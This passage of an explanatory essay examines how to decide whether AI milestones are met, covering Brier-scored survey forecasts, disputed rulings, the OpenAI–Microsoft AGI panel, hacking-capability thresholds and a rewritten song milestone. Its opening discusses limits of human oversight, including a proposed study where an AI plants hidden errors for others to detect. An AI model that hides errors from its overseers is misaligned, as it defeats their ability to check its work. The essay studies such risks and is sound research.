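Bowkis and colleagues consider versions of these proposals and find problems with each. Nobody can measure whether a skill has carried over to questions that people can't grade. A debate may depend on a step that experts disagree about, and existing methods don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share a hidden weakness. Scientists often corrected their errors because a failed theory was survivable, but releasing a dangerous AI might not be.

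The argument gives a strong reason not to treat human approval as proof of safety, but it doesn't show how often serious errors would get through. That is an empirical question, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying it with tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for a layperson. Laypeople would judge the work with an AI's help, and researchers would compare their judgments with the experts'. In another proposed experiment, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use AI to find them. The worry would be much harder to dismiss if the second team missed many of the errors. Finding nearly all of them would be encouraging, though the experiment would only test errors that the first team knew how to plant.

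## When a capability counts as reached

In February 2023, a researcher set out to score the 2016 survey's forecasts by judging each of its 32 milestones. This was hard because the survey counted a milestone as feasible if any of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year, even if none chose to, and outsiders can't observe what a lab could do. The researcher therefore counted a milestone as met only if someone had publicly achieved it. Because a feasible milestone could take a year to reach, the researcher could check only about five and a half years of forecasts.

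By this standard, AI had met 10 milestones. The experts had expected about nine, a figure that comes from adding up their probabilities, so that ten milestones with a 20% chance each would count as two. But forecasters can get the total right and still be wrong about which milestones AI will reach. The *Brier score* checks each forecast separately:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given to a milestone, and *o* is 1 if AI met it and 0 if not. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of winning the World Series of Poker, and the scorer ruled that it was good enough to win, so that forecast adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum. They gave it a 10% chance of writing quicksort, and the scorer ruled that it had done so, which adds 0.81. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% adds 0.25 whatever happens, so someone who always answers 50%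 scores 0.25.

The experts scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29). This suggests they judged the overall pace well. The score is weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first, because giving all 32 a 30% chance would have scored almost the same. However, nobody knew in 2016 that 30% was about right.

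The scorer rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, the only probabilities in the questions. Drawing straight lines between those points instead gives a score of about 0.22, so the rounding made little difference. The wording of the questions may have mattered more. Respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a Top 40 song gave a median of 10 years, while those asked for the chance of it happening within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. The score covers only the first kind of question.

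### Four disputed rulings

Commenters soon challenged several of the rulings. The scorer had ruled against the history essay because nobody seemed to have published an essay written entirely by AI that had earned high marks. A teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. This surprised one commenter, because school essays seemed an obvious use for the program. The commenter later found a convincing demonstration with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The scorer agreed that it passed but kept the ruling because the chatbot had come out after the cut-off. The developers had obviously built it earlier, so the scorer accepted that the opposite ruling would also be reasonable.

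For the translation milestone, a commenter ran a few quick tests of ChatGPT and thought it translated as well as an untrained bilingual person. The scorer asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they could translate web pages better than AI, though one had taken a university module in translation and so was not clearly "unskilled at translation". The milestone requires testing most types of text and most popular languages, which neither the commenter nor the scorer had done.

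The StarCraft milestone requires a system to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time". DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, including many professionals, and the scorer at first counted the milestone as reached. A commenter pointed out that AlphaStar had not beaten the champions on equal terms. It had won two thirds of its games against one champion, Serral, but only when he played under heavy restrictions. The scorer reversed the ruling. Another commenter replied that AlphaStar had played with a limit on its own speed and might have beaten anyone without that limit.

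The quicksort dispute was about what "given" means. Under the full milestone, the system "is given only" a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists going through quicksort. One critic thought that language models didn't qualify, because they learn from huge amounts of public code, which includes many quicksort programs. The scorer read "given" as referring to the request, not to the training. The Go milestone supports this reading, because it uses the phrase "training only on" to limit training. But examples of lists being sorted are most useful to a system that has to work out the method from them, which suggests that whoever wrote the milestone had such a system in mind.

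The table shows how much these rulings matter. The last two rows apply the scorer's method to the published forecasts.

| Rulings | Milestones met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 | 0.19 |
| Revised: StarCraft not met, explaining game moves met | 10 | 0.21 |
| Revised, with the essay also met | 11 | 0.24 |
| Revised, with the essay and translation also met | 12 | 0.26 |
| Revised, with quicksort not met | 9 | 0.19 |

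Reversing the StarCraft ruling did not change the score because the experts had given that milestone a 50% chance. The whole change from 0.19 to 0.21 came from the milestone on explaining game moves, which they had given only a 10% chance. If the essay and translation milestones both count as met, the experts did slightly worse than someone who always answers 50%.

### The same milestones in later surveys

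In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and included all 32 milestones again, "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be achieved". Leaving out the milestones that AI had already met would have required someone to decide which ones those were. Apart from minor edits, the wording was the same as in 2016. Compared with a similar survey in 2022, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 milestones and later for 11.

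Repeating the questions makes the surveys easier to compare, but it doesn't settle the disputes. In 2022, the median respondent still expected several milestones to take years, though the scorer considered them already met. The respondents may not have kept up with other parts of their field, or they may have read the milestones more strictly than the scorer did. We can't tell which from the forecasts.

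Even in 2016, respondents may have had different achievements in mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists the answers of a small group from that survey. Three of them estimated the chance that AI could write the history essay within 50 years, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. They may have disagreed about the future of AI, or one of them may have imagined a much better essay than the others did.

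The seven new milestones in the 2023 survey have more specific criteria. For example, a system that repeats a published machine-learning study has to meet the standards of an existing reproducibility competition. A system that adjusts a language model has to improve the model's score on a benchmark chosen beforehand.

### What a milestone has to settle

A milestone may require one success or regular success. The poker milestone requires a system that plays "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", but even an excellent player will usually lose a large tournament. In a field of 8,000, a player twenty times as likely to win as the average entrant has a 1 in 400 chance. A weak program could also win once by luck. The average result over many thousands of hands would be much better evidence of skill than one tournament win.

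Success also becomes easier if the developers can choose which attempt to enter. Another milestone is a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. If each of an AI's manuscripts has a 0.5% chance of being that good, 1,000 manuscripts have a 99% chance of including at least one. A publisher could then have a best-seller even though the AI's typical manuscript is not worth printing. If an editor had to read all 1,000 to find it, the editor deserves some of the credit, but if the AI selected it, that selection is part of the AI's capability.

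The survey asked about what labs could do, but the scorer judged milestones by what labs had done. This difference mattered for *Angry Birds*, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. Experts had expected AI to beat the best players within about four years. The scorer found no public success and ruled the milestone unmet, mainly because no major lab seemed to have seriously tried. "Not tested" would have been a more accurate ruling.

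People can easily misremember which humans the AI is being compared with. One commenter argued that AI had not reached the milestone for transcribing speech because it was not close to the best human transcribers, but withdrew the objection after rereading the milestone, which requires only the standard of "a typical human". The scorer relied on a comparison between OpenAI's Whisper program and professionals, which is a harder test than the milestone requires. But the milestone also specifies a noisy place and a variety of accents, and another commenter found that Whisper did worse than a typical person on a recording like that.

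Some of the newer milestones are clearer about how much help a system may receive. For example, one requires a system to build a website that takes payments, working from a set of specifications "without more input from humans". A programmer therefore can't fix its mistakes, but the milestone doesn't mention cost. An AI would meet it even if it spent $50,000 on computing to build a site that a freelancer would build for $2,000. The surveys did include cost in their definition of human-level AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 wording, "unaided machines" must do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

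Finally, someone has to decide whether a milestone has been reached. To reach the milestone on explaining game moves, an AI has to give an explanation that feels "concise and complete to a layman". The scorer alone decided that ChatGPT had done so, after playing Scrabble with it and asking it to imagine watching another program play a video game for ten seconds and explain the moves. That decision moved the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. ChatGPT's answers seemed clear, but it had seen no game in the second test, so it could not have been explaining real moves. A panel of laypeople might also have approved a false explanation, because the milestone depends only on how the explanation feels.

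### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

A mistaken ruling on a survey milestone does little harm, but Microsoft and OpenAI once tied a good deal of money to whether OpenAI had built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

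OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is far easier to measure than how AI compares with humans across most of the economy, but it is poor evidence of general intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or lose money on a highly capable system that it gives away. The test also depended on what the systems could earn rather than what they had earned, so the two companies might still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met it.

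In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared it had AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. According to OpenAI (2025), its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it, so neither could credibly decide alone. Because the announced process began only when OpenAI made a declaration, the panel could reject a false claim but could not address a failure to announce AGI that already existed.

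An independent panel still needs a standard to apply. OpenAI and Microsoft named no members, gave no criteria and did not define AGI when they announced the panel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. Experts might have read the charter's definition differently, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and it may or may not include physical work.

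The panel no longer has a role. Under the amended agreement of April 2026, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) stated that the panel no longer exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

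Brockman ended the launch of GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did. Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI's launch page did not call Astra AGI. Six months earlier, while the panel agreement was still in force, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have led to a formal review with a great deal of money at stake. By September 2026, nobody had to check Brockman's opinion.

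### Safety thresholds and the burden of proof

AI companies also decide whether their own systems have become dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels that require stronger safeguards, and "Critical" is the highest level for hacking. According to Goldstuck, OpenAI says Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit well-protected systems without a person guiding every step.

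In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it, and restricted access to the model's strongest hacking functions. A forecaster could date this capability to August or September, depending on whether it counts as reached when OpenAI suspects it or when OpenAI confirms it.

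Someone who claims that AI can write a Taylor Swift song is usually expected to prove it. For a dangerous capability, it can make sense to reverse the burden, so that the developer has to show that the capability is absent. The reason is the difference in cost between the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the company treats the capability as reached, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Caution is cheaper whenever

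*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that unnecessary restrictions would cost a company $50 million in lost sales, and that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions would cause $5 billion in damage. The company should then restrict the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1%. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $45 million with restrictions and $500 million without them. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that restrictions would prevent all the damage. But even if the damage were only $500 million, the threshold would be about 9%, far below an even chance.

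The same reasoning calls for stronger evidence when overestimating an AI is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a drug company is considering using AI to translate its safety leaflets. If it wrongly decides that the AI is good enough, the errors will cost $1 million. If it wrongly decides that the AI isn't, it will spend an unnecessary $10,000 on translators. The company should switch to AI only if it is at least 99% sure that the AI is good enough. A 60% chance that a model has a capability is therefore more than enough to justify restricting access to a hacking tool, but far too low to justify replacing the translators.

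Tests can hardly ever rule a capability out, which is a weakness of a rule based on what a company "cannot rule out". If a model fails a hacking task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 3%. It takes about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Even then, the result applies only to the tools and instructions in the test, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a different harness can change the result. A company that had to rule out every possibility could never release anything. A useful threshold therefore has to state how low the success rate must be, on which tasks, and how hard the testers must try to make the model succeed.

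Such rulings may become more common. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman have also proposed that AI companies agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Under such an agreement, the companies would need a shared way to tell when a system had reached the next step. Someone other than the developer would also need to check, since a developer could save money by deciding that its model was still on the step below.

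### Moving the goalposts

AI researchers have long complained that when a system passes a test, critics decide that the test never mattered. Suppose a critic says in 2016 that AI will never write a history essay that earns high grades. A teacher later gives an AI's essay top marks, and the critic replies that it doesn't count because the AI doesn't care about the subject. This reply evades the original claim, which was about grades, and nobody checks whether pupils care about the subject when grading their essays.

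A changed standard may also correct a bad test. Researchers who re-tested Microsoft's claim of parity in translation changed the raters and the material only after Microsoft had announced its result. But about half of the Chinese sentences in the original test had been translated from English, which would have been a flaw even if Microsoft's system had done badly. A good way to recognize such a correction is to ask whether the objection would have been just as strong if the AI had failed. It also helps to apply the new standard to people. Most professional translators would fail too if a critic demanded a 300-page translation without a single error.

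People who want to claim success can also change the criteria, usually to make them easier to meet. Tech Trenches lists three tests for AGI that OpenAI has used or accepted: economically valuable work in the charter, profit in the reported contract, and Brockman's personal judgment at the launch. The profit test is the easiest to defend because it was meant to divide money between two companies and did not replace the charter's definition, which has never changed. Brockman's remark is harder to defend because he welcomed the AGI era without showing that Astra met that definition. Tech Trenches also points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. GDPval was the most relevant benchmark OpenAI had, though its omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly.

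According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize responded to Astra by saying that a near-perfect score on its benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. A test can be a good measure of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games without measuring everything else. ARC Prize would be moving the goalposts in the other direction only if it had promised that such a score would prove AGI.

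Disputing whether AI has met the quicksort milestone falls between evasion and correction. A critic who says the task was meant to test learning from a few examples may well be right about what its writers wanted, though the wording doesn't clearly say so. The fairest response is to keep on record that AI met the milestone on one reading, and then write a new, harder milestone that mentions training.

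### The Taylor Swift milestone, rewritten

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of making a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work by 2028. Someone will soon have to decide whether they were right, and the original wording leaves that person far too much freedom. Here is a version that two strangers could apply without consulting each other:

1. The artist has had at least three number-one albums in the United States, agrees to the test, and lends ten finished songs that no listener in the test has heard.
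2. The developers hand over a fixed version of their system before anyone outside the artist's team receives the songs. The system may have trained on anything the artist has already released.
3. For each real song, the organisers write a brief of up to 50 words that gives its subject, mood, tempo and length. The system makes 90 complete songs from each brief, as audio files, with no human help. The organisers use all 900.
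4. The organisers recruit 1,000 listeners who have each matched at least 16 out of 20 short clips to the right album by the artist. They assign 900 of them at random to the main test and the other 100 to a check.
5. In the main test, each listener hears one AI song and the real song with the same brief, in full and in random order. The listener knows that exactly one is real and has to pick out the AI's. No two listeners hear the same AI song.
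6. In the check, the other 100 listeners do the same with songs by an older AI system, named in advance. If fewer than 65 of them pick out the AI's song, the test is void.
7. In a valid test, the system meets the milestone if between 430 and 470 of the 900 listeners pick out the AI's song. With any other number, it fails.
8. An auditor named in advance counts and publishes the answers. The milestone's date is the day the system finished the songs. If nobody has completed a valid test by the closing date, the forecasts are void.

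The range in condition 7 amounts to an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. With 900 listeners, any result from 430 to 470 keeps the whole 90% confidence interval between 45% and 55%. If the songs are indistinguishable, the system has about an 83% chance of passing. Because the organisers use every song, the result describes the system's typical work, and a few terrible songs will count against it. The check with an older system guards against a panel that can't hear any difference.

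A forecaster might reasonably dislike some of the choices in these conditions. Like the original, they set no limit on cost. The quiz could have required 18 right answers instead of 16. The test also wouldn't detect a system that uses the same chorus in every song, because each listener hears only one song. But forecasters would know all of this before giving a probability, and someone who cared about variety could write a separate milestone for a whole album.

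Before using the new wording, the organisers should test it. They could invent a dozen results and have two people who have never met judge each one. The results should include awkward cases, such as the artist releasing one of the ten songs early or a developer restarting the system after a crash. If the two judges disagree about a case, the organisers can fix the wording before anyone has a forecast to defend. No wording will make every result satisfying. If 472 listeners pick out the AI's songs, the system has missed the threshold by two listeners, and both judges would have to rule that it failed, even though its developers will surely complain.
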